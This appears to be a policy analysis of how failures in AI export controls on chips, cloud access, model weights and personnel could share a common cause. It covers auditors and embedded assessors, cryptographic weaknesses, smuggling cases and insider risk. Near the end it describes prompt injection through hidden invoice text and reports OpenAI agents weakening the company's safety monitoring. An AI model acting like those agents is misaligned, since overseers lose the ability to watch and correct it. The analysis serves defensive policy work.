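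The weakest part of this argument is the threat of punishment. An export ban on Nvidia would hurt American allies and investors, and probably the government's own AI plans, so Nvidia's managers may doubt that BIS would impose one. A fine is more likely, but the $300 million Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 is less than a day's revenue for Nvidia. The benefit of seeing more also depends on whether a company's departments share what they know. Some may keep their records apart for legal reasons, or because nobody has paid to connect them.

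To test much of this, an auditor could create 100 disguised customers with realistic ownership papers and send each one to the chip and cloud teams of the same company. If each team accepts 20 and their mistakes are independent, about four customers should get past both. If 15 do, the teams share a weakness.

The auditor should then repeat the test with a chip seller and a cloud company that have no connection. If 15 customers again pass both checks, the disguises were hard to see through, as some inputs were hard for all the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment. If only five pass both, the common company is the more likely cause. The number that fail both checks also matters, because an integrated company that rejects 95 of the 100 at both checks is a better guard than two unconnected companies that each accept 20, even if the integrated company's few mistakes always coincide.

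The test would miss commercial pressure, because the invented customers have no spending history. Measuring that pressure would require internal records, which could be used to check, for example, whether compliance staff reject large customers less often than small ones with similar paperwork, whether approvals rise at the end of a quarter, and how long the cloud team keeps serving a customer after the chip team has dropped it. Companies don't normally publish such figures, so neither side can currently prove its case.

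The dependency map covers the case where managers at one large integrated company let its checks slip. All four layers are marked "partial" because other companies would keep checking, but a barred customer may need only one lax supplier. These marks are inferences from what the companies do, and no measured failures support them.

Companies that both run clouds and hold weights deserve the most attention. Suppose that in a lax year the cloud and weight layers each fail with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, while the chip and personnel layers stay at 0.1. A barred company then gets computing power with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, a model with the same probability, and both with probability 0.37<sup>2</sup>, or 13.7 per cent. The probability of getting both was only 9.7 per cent when an overloaded BIS weakened the chip and cloud layers by the same amount, because both of those layers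 restrict computing power.

### Outside auditors and embedded assessors

Outside checks could make the controls less dependent on what companies report about themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three largest American cloud companies, did not sign.

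The signers have agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The published commitments cover model safety and do not mention checks on customers, so Nvidia could meet every deadline without an auditor checking who buys its chips.

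Some assessors have already started work inside the laboratories. Anthropic has given employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the principle that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with staff.

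*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is too large to depend on that money, but since December 2025 it has had a business unit that helps clients adopt Anthropic's models. The H200 rule would disqualify a testing laboratory that gained from an export in a similar way.

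Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report on the October terms. For the first large assessment, however, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still disclose that it had made these redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

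Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed the social ties, and they have not stopped it from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR lacks the protection of government bank examiners, whom a bank cannot dismiss.

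OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already published the areas and principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, including time to fix problems before publication. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, published unusually full terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management.

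Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

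| Outside check | Who pays | Who can limit what it publishes | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 testing laboratory | Normally the exporter, by fee | The result goes to BIS, not the public | Chip, for performance only |
| Accord auditors | Presumably the company that hires them | Depends on each contract | Model safety, with no stated role in customer checks |
| METR at Anthropic | No payment, free use of models | Anthropic, by redaction | Personnel, for AI agents only |
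| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment, OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI, by redaction and a ban on results about internal models | Personnel, for AI agents only |

The embedded assessors mostly examine whether models behave as their developers intend. This matters for the personnel layer because AI agents can also be insiders. But BIS cannot use their findings to learn who rents a data centre in Malaysia, and testing a model for deception will not reveal whether somebody has copied its weights.

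Auditors could cover much more of the controls if companies or the government widened their task. The auditors due by 31 December could run the disguised-customer test on chip and cloud sales, and send BIS the full results even if the public version were redacted. If the companies paid into a common fund and BIS chose each company's auditor, auditors would have less reason to please the companies they checked. None of this would let anyone inspect a buyer's data centre in China, so the list of remote users in an H200 application would still depend on the buyer's word.

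## Dependence on the same security technology

Some controls rely on technology rather than on trusting what people say. A chip can send a signed message that identifies it, a cloud customer has to log in, and a laboratory can encrypt its model weights so that a copied file is useless without the key. All of these controls use cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, and they often use the same few algorithms.

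### Signatures, logins and firmware

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the private key and that nobody has altered the message. A thief who copies the private key can make signatures that pass the same check.

In the chip layer, signatures can help prove a chip's identity and location. The manufacturer signs the firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions. The chip loads only firmware with a valid signature. It can then use its own private key to sign a statement about its identity and the software it is running, a process called attestation.

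A cloud login system checks a user's password or device and issues a token, a short signed message that other services accept as proof of identity. The token shows only that someone controls an approved account, so a disguised Chinese company that has passed the ownership checks can get a valid token without forging anything.

To protect model weights, the laboratory encrypts the files and keeps the key in a separate store. The store releases the key only to staff and programs that the login system has approved, so an attacker who compromises the login system can obtain the key and decrypt the weights.

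| | A signing key is stolen | A login system is compromised | An algorithm is weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip layer | Proof of a chip's identity, location or firmware | Confidential records of sales and investigations | The same proofs, for every chip that uses the algorithm |
| Cloud layer | Proof that a user is an approved customer | Control over who has an account | Proof of identity at every cloud company that uses the algorithm |
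| Weight layer | Proof that a user may read the weights | The key that unlocks the weights | Secrecy of weights sent over a network, and perhaps of the key |

A stolen key affects the systems that accept it, usually at one company, which can replace the key within days of discovering the theft, whereas a weakened algorithm affects every company that uses it and can take years to replace.

### The Microsoft key theft of 2023

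In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US ambassador to China and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

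They had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer email. Tokens signed with it should not have worked for organisations' accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked them meant they were accepted. With both the key and the flaw, the group could open essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, anywhere in the world. This was a minimal cut set with two members, but both were weaknesses in one company's login system.

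Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the procedure led to a major outage. It had no automatic warning about old keys. As with the extinguishers at Browns Ferry, avoiding one kind of failure, in this case outages, made another worse.

The State Department found the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff noticed unusual access to mailboxes on 15 June, and the next day a rule they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts. The rule used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Nine months later, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a secret quantum computer, and still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

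The case shows how much access one credential can give inside a large cloud company, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hold frontier models as well as customer accounts. The hackers were after email, though, so the case is not evidence of how often anyone steals model weights. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so the weakness was not common to the whole industry. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board who had endorsed its harsh conclusions, describes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* a significant effort by Microsoft since then to improve its basic security.

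A similar theft at a company that hosts AI models would threaten the weights more than the computing power. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up one terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. An intruder using 760 H100s through a customer's account would have to run them for months to gain much, and the customer would see the bill.

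### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both had planned to move their own systems to these standards over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

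The National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the US government's classified networks, had already responded on 2 December by urging operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA and two other federal offices said in a joint statement the same day that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

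Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He also saw no immediate threat, and expected exploitation to remain "the domain of national security" and out of criminals' reach. This is less reassuring for AI laboratories than for bank customers, because the laboratories' most capable attackers work for states.

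None of these organisations has named the algorithms. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, studied which methods the NSA flags in its guidance and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. His analysis, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), also suggests that RSA, an older method, may be safe for now. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told the security writer Bruce Schneier that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is impractical. The NSA does not say in its guidance that any of the algorithms it flags is broken.

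The safest inference for the AI controls is that two companies using the same algorithm are both exposed to its weaknesses, even if they have never shared a supplier, an office or code, because those weaknesses are mathematical. This shared exposure resembles the common faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment, except that here everyone deliberately followed the same standard.

Encrypted weights on a disk are probably less exposed than weights in transit. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA told organisations to list their public-key algorithms, which use linked pairs of keys for signatures and for setting up secure connections. Laboratories normally encrypt large files with a different type of algorithm that has a single secret key, but they may use public-key methods to send that key or to log in to the store that holds it. The NSA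 also warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. Somebody who recorded a transfer of weights between two data centres in 2026 might be able to read it in 2029, although the model might be worth little by then.

This does not mean that any AI control has failed. Outsiders can't tell how much computing power an attack would take, or whether it would work against a particular chip, cloud login or key store.

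If somebody stole a model that can find weaknesses like these, it could also help them attack the cryptography in the other layers, so a failure of the weight layer could lead to more failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened security around their most capable models.

### A new dependence after the switch

Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies publicly backed a faster move to the post-quantum standards. They include the cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Once they have all moved, their controls will share a new mathematical basis, because the two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late November Anthropic published separate research on lattices that does not break either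 standard but that the company said lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of mathematics.

Moving to the new algorithms is still the better choice, since only the old ones have a known weakness. But operators need to be able to change algorithms again without rebuilding their systems. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility*, published the day after the NSA's warning, advises organisations to plan for this because cryptography is now developing faster than they are used to.

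Hardware is the hardest part to change because a chip may have an algorithm built into its circuits, while a data centre can update its login software overnight. The NSA told operators to decide what to do about equipment they can't update, and warned that replacements could be costly. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, but that rule does not cover AI chips sold to a commercial data centre in Malaysia, for example.

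Deadlines elsewhere are later. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. Accounts of the American deadline differ. Otto gives 2030 for the whole federal government, while Matishak and Martin give 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration could take important systems down, and an outage led Microsoft to stop replacing its keys.

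### Chip location checks

Nvidia has built software that can estimate a chip's location, which is the kind of check the proposed Chip Security Act would require. The software measures how long a chip takes to exchange messages with servers that Nvidia runs, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

The method works because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. In 10 milliseconds, a signal can cover at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so a chip that replies within that time is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because busy networks also cause delays.

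Timing shows only that some machine replied, so attestation has to show which chip it was and that nobody has tampered with its software. Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than the older Hopper generation. It was still examining options for Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200.

The location check therefore depends on Nvidia's firmware, keys and servers. It is partly independent of the existing checks on buyers because it can detect fraud that a review of paperwork would miss, such as a false delivery address. But it still relies on Nvidia, which sells the chips and would lose business if the check exposed a large customer. It also adds nothing to cloud controls, because a barred company can rent a chip from abroad while the chip stays at its declared location.

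Customers also install the software voluntarily, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes may limit its use against smugglers. Suppose 100 buyers try to divert chips and the paper checks catch 80. If a compulsory location check catches three quarters of the remaining 20, five succeed, but all 20 succeed if the check is voluntary and they decline to install it.

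If the check were compulsory, BIS would still have to use the same overstretched agents to investigate chips that stop reporting. Remote shutdown would be quicker, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that it is unclear whether Nvidia can do this, and that China's cybersecurity regulator has summoned the company for questioning about the verification functions. A shutdown command would also create a new shared cause of failure, since anyone who gained control of it could disable lawful customers' chips.

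The event on the dependency map is the compromise of a login system that a cloud company uses for its customers and a laboratory uses for its weights. The cloud, weight and personnel layers are marked "partial" because ownership checks, limits on outgoing data and staff vetting would still work, though the weight layer would suffer most. The chip layer is marked "none" because sellers currently check buyers mainly through documents. It would change to "partial" if sellers came to rely on location checks. These marks are inferences, and the 2023 theft supports them only by showing how far such a compromise can spread.

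### Reducing the dependence

| Measure | What it protects against | What the controls may still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | One theft that opens several systems | The algorithm, and the staff who manage the keys | More keys to guard and replace |
| Different suppliers | A flaw or theft at one company | Standards that all suppliers follow | Duplicate contracts and expertise |
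| Offline storage | Intruders who come in over a network | Staff with physical access | Slow access, and no use for a model that is serving customers |
| Physical inspection | False electronic proof of any kind | Inspectors, and the host country's consent | Travel and staff time |

If customer accounts and the weight store have separate keys, an attacker who wants access to both has to steal two keys. An attacker who needs access to either one gets a second chance if the first theft fails, as with separate customer databases.

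Separate keys do not protect against a weakened algorithm. An operator can reduce this risk by securing a connection with an old and a new algorithm together, so that an attacker has to break both. This takes more computing and makes the software more complicated, which creates new opportunities for mistakes.

Some protections keep working after a login system has failed. If a laboratory let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the network holding its weights, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 100 days. The hackers of 2023 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and in six weeks they could have taken less than half of such a model. The limit is useful only if a stolen login can't be used to change it, so it needs its own administrator or fixed hardware. It also slows down engineers who have good reasons to move large files.

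Physical inspection depends least on cryptography, because an inspector can read serial numbers off the machines without having to trust a digital signature. The inspector also does not have to check every chip. If 500 of a data centre's 10,000 chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. But BIS has few officers abroad, and they can enter a foreign data centre only if its owner and the local government let them in.

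## People and AI agents with access to several layers

Every technical protection has people who can switch it off. A laboratory may encrypt its weights and limit outgoing data, but somebody decides who gets the key and somebody can raise the limit. These people are insiders, and so are AI agents with the same authorised access. An insider may help a barred company for money, out of loyalty, under threat or because an attacker has tricked them. If the insider's access covers two layers, both can fail without a technical flaw in either.

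The table shows what people in five typical jobs can access. "Alone" means one person in the job could get a barred company past the control. "With help" means somebody else would also have to cooperate or make a mistake.

| Role | Chip layer | Cloud layer | Weight layer | Personnel layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip engineer | With help, by weakening the firmware that identifies chips | No | No | Alone, by passing on chip designs |
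| Server salesperson | With help, by vouching for a false buyer | With help, if the employer also rents out servers | No | No |
| Cloud administrator | No | Alone, by approving or hiding an account | With help, if the cloud hosts a laboratory's models | Alone, by passing on how large clusters run |
| Laboratory researcher | No | With help, by sharing the laboratory's own computing power | Alone, if allowed to copy weights | Alone, by passing on training methods |
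| Licensing official | With help, by favouring an application | With help, in the same way | No | With help, on deemed exports |

These marks are inferences about typical jobs, and access at a particular company may be much wider or narrower. The licensing official reaches three layers but has no access to models through the job. Other departments also review licence applications. The cloud administrator and the laboratory researcher deserve more attention because each can reach both computing power and models, the two things a barred company needs.

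### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The jury found he had stolen trade secrets about Google's AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. His access therefore covered both the design of the chips and the running of the clusters.

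Prosecutors told the jury that Ding copied documents into Apple's Notes app and saved them as PDFs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. Software that looks for copied files may miss text pasted into a note. While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

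Google learned of this second job at the end of 2023, about nineteen months after the uploads began, because Ding had appeared as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google's security staff then found camera footage showing that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a US office on three days that December while Ding was in China, according to the first indictment, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. The badge system was meant to provide an independent record of where employees were, but Ding could falsify it with one colleague's help.

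In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage convictions on 20 August but upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding was appealing when the State Department sanctioned his business network in October (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, *US sanctions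 five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

Ding got past the personnel layer. That layer failed in the full sense only if a barred company gained something useful from the files, and Ding has argued that he never managed to disclose the secrets, according to Courthouse News. The jury's findings do not include the theft of model weights. Ding would also have needed thousands of advanced chips for the supercomputer he described, so the chip controls were still an obstacle.

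Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This is not very reassuring, because the engineer still copied files for about a year, and a more careful thief would not have spoken at a public conference.

### The Super Micro charges

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the men used a company in Southeast Asia to order servers meant for customers in China (Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

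In their announcement, prosecutors gave only one specific figure for servers sent to China, at least $510 million over about three weeks in spring 2025. Even at $500,000 a server, that would be about 1,000 servers. If the figure is right and each server held eight chips, a common design, the chip controls failed to stop more than ten times as many chips as the 760 or so H100s that reach the cloud rule's threshold. The $2.5 billion that news reports often give as the value of the diverted servers is what the Southeast Asian company spent on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025.

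Super Micro's compliance staff noticed how fast the orders were growing, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear the buyer had enough data-centre space for all the servers.

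Prosecutors also allege that the group set out thousands of dummy servers in warehouses for a company audit in August 2025 and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies. The company and the department relied on the same kind of check, so the same dummies could deceive both. Checking serial numbers does not depend on cryptography, but someone can peel off the labels. Switching on a few randomly chosen machines would have exposed the dummies.

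Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027. Sun's plea does not prove that Liaw or Chang is guilty.

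Super Micro is not a defendant. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an inquiry led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. An earlier board inquiry, in 2024, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company was evading the controls, although the alleged scheme was already running. If one transaction in ten had been fraudulent, a random sample of only 11 would have missed all the fraudulent ones 31 per cent of the time.

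In their announcement, prosecutors credited the FBI and BIS with the investigation but did not explain what first led them to the scheme. Sun's plea establishes a conspiracy to evade the chip layer. If the charges against Liaw and Chang are also true, this was a cascade, because Super Micro's failure to supervise its own people caused its checks on the buyer to fail. The charges do not concern rented computing power or model weights, so the case is not evidence that those layers would have worked.

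Outsiders have tried a similar trick with less success. In March 2026 US authorities charged three people with trying to buy servers for China in the names of Thai companies. According to the Department of Justice, one of them ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 and certified that the servers were not going to China. The supplier's compliance checks stopped that order and a later attempt to buy 500 more, Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. These are also allegations, and a single comparison can't show how often compliance checks work. But the case is consistent with the idea that a false buyer has a much better chance if somebody inside the supplier will vouch for it.

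In a similar case against insiders, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people on 24 August over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The nine include an Nvidia manager whom prosecutors called the "key figure" in authorising the chips' release. Prosecutors said 74 servers reached China and an attempt to send another 56 failed. Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrest of two former employees.

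In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren argued from the New York indictment that BIS could no longer base licensing decisions on assurances from executives with a financial stake in the outcome. But somebody with such a stake has to sell the servers, so a company also has to decide what that person can do without anyone else's agreement.

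### Ten administrators or twenty

Suppose a company rents out computing power and also hosts a laboratory's models. It needs ten people who can approve customer accounts and ten who can manage access to the models' weights. It can give both powers to ten administrators or one power each to twenty, and either way it makes twenty grants of access.

Any one of the ten broad administrators could defeat both the cloud and weight layers alone. With the twenty narrow administrators, it would take two people, one from each group of ten, and there are 10 × 10 = 100 such pairs.

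A hundred pairs may sound worse than ten people, but both members of a pair have to go wrong. If each administrator has a 1 per cent chance a year of betraying the company or falling for a trick, independently of the others, at least one of the ten broad administrators does so with probability

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.096,

and both layers can then fail together. With narrow access, each layer still fails with probability 0.096, but both fail in the same year with probability 0.096<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.9 per cent. Narrow access makes a joint failure about ten times less likely, although each layer is exactly as reliable as before.

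Narrow access also raises the probability that at least one layer fails, from 9.6 per cent with ten people to 18.2 per cent with twenty, because more people could go wrong. Splitting server sales from cloud accounts, for example, gives a company that only wants computing power twenty people to approach instead of ten. Splitting cloud accounts from model weights makes more sense, because a barred company usually needs both.

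Insiders may also recruit each other. Suppose that when only one of the two groups has a rogue administrator, that person has a one in ten chance of recruiting somebody in the other group. The probability of a joint failure then rises from 0.9 to 2.6 per cent, which is still far below 9.6 per cent.

### One AI model in many jobs

AI agents make it harder to count insiders. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. The figure measures code rather than access, and engineers still direct and review the work. But code keeps running after its author loses access, so a mistake in a login check remains until somebody finds it. Many other firms use the same few models to write code, run systems and watch for misuse.

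Human administrators differ in training, temperament and money troubles, and a forged message that fools one often fails with another. Copies of one model have the same weights, so a message that fools one copy will probably fool many of the others. Copies can still respond differently, because companies give their agents different instructions and a model's output is partly random. An attacker can also rent the same model and try thousands of messages in private until one works, which isn't possible with a particular human administrator.

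Using one model to supervise itself has a similar weakness. If hidden text in a supplier's invoice causes an agent to open a new account, another copy reviewing the agent's work may be misled by the same text. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made some of the same mistakes despite working separately, and two copies of a model have far more in common than two programmers.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An agent can therefore weaken a control even when no one has been bribed and no attacker is involved.

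Twenty agents running on the same model count as twenty separate insiders when assessing the risk of stolen logins, because a thief who takes one agent's login gets only that agent's access. But a fault in the model can affect all twenty at once, so for that risk they count as one insider. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance a year of a fault that makes every copy misuse its access. Limiting each agent to one layer would not reduce the chance that this fault makes both layers fail, which would still be 1 per cent a year.

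The agents' 1 per cent chance of losing both layers in a year is about the same as for twenty people with narrow access. Single failures are less likely with the agents, because only one model can go wrong instead of twenty people. However, a fault in the model affects every company that uses it at once. Ten companies with separate human staff would almost never all lose both layers in the same year, but if all ten use the same model, the chance is 1 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, and it may be much higher while attackers are looking for such a fault.

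Agents have some advantages over people. An agent has no relatives to threaten or debts to pay off, a company can record everything it does, and the developer can correct a fault in every copy at about the same time. If a cloud company and a laboratory choose models from different developers, their agents should share fewer faults, although developers train their models on much of the same text.

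The dependency map marks an insider with access to several layers as "partial" in all four columns. Sun's guilty plea supports the mark for chips, and Ding's theft convictions support the mark for personnel. The marks for the cloud and weight layers are inferences from the table of roles. Neither case involved a person who both defeated a control on computing power and stole a model.

### Separate duties, second approvals and short access

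Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Two-person approval leaves people's access unchanged but requires a colleague to agree before certain actions go ahead. The table applies both measures to the ten or twenty administrators, again with a 1 per cent chance that any given person or model goes wrong in a year.

| Arrangement | Fewest insiders who can defeat both layers | Both layers fail | At least one fails |
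|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, two powers each | 1 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Twenty people, one power each | 2 | 0.9% | 18.2% |
| Ten people, two powers each, second approval | 2 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Twenty people, one power each, second approval | 4 | 0.002% | 0.9% |
| Twenty accounts run by one AI model | 1 model | 1.0% | 1.0% |

On these assumptions, a second approval helps more than narrow access because it reduces single failures as well as joint ones. But it works only if the second person reads the request. If colleagues approve half of all requests without reading them, the probability for ten people rises from 0.4 per cent to 5 per cent. A dishonest insider can raise it further by learning which colleague never reads the requests. A second approval from another copy of the same model leaves the last row of the table unchanged.

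Super Micro had already separated some duties. Its sales staff found the buyers, and its compliance staff could stop the shipments. If the indictment is right, this failed because senior people in sales could pressure compliance and influence the choice of auditor. The person who can lift a hold should therefore not report to anyone who gains from the sale, and the seller should have no say in who inspects the buyer. These rules are hard to apply to a co-founder who sits on the board, since almost everyone at the company is junior to him. For very large orders, the second approval may have to come from outside the company.

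Short-lived access expires after a set time, so an administrator has to request it for each task. Ten people with permanent access to the weights have a combined 87,600 hours of access a year. If each needs it for two hours a week, short-lived access cuts the total to 1,040 hours, about 1 per cent of that. This is very effective against a thief who steals a login at a random moment, but much less so against an insider, who can wait for the next legitimate session. Two hours can be nearly enough to copy a large model, so the limit on outgoing data is still needed.

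None of these measures would have been certain to stop Ding. An engineer may need to read technical documents every day, so no company can require a second person's approval each time someone opens one. Dividing documents by project would have reduced what he could collect. A company can also compare what people read with what they are working on, but curious engineers will set off many false alarms.

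### Small teams that need broad access

Engineers often object that the best people need access to everything. When a training run fails at night, the fault may lie in the chips, the network or the model, and only a few people understand all three. If each of them can access only one part of the system, an expensive cluster may sit idle while they wait for each other. And if a team of four assigns each layer to a different person, a layer has no cover whenever someone is on holiday.

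The arithmetic partly supports keeping the team small, because fewer people can then misuse their access. If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the probability that at least one does is about 3 per cent for three people with access to both layers, compared with 9.6 per cent for ten. A company that brings in seventeen more administrators just to separate duties gets fewer failures of both layers at once but far more failures of a single layer.

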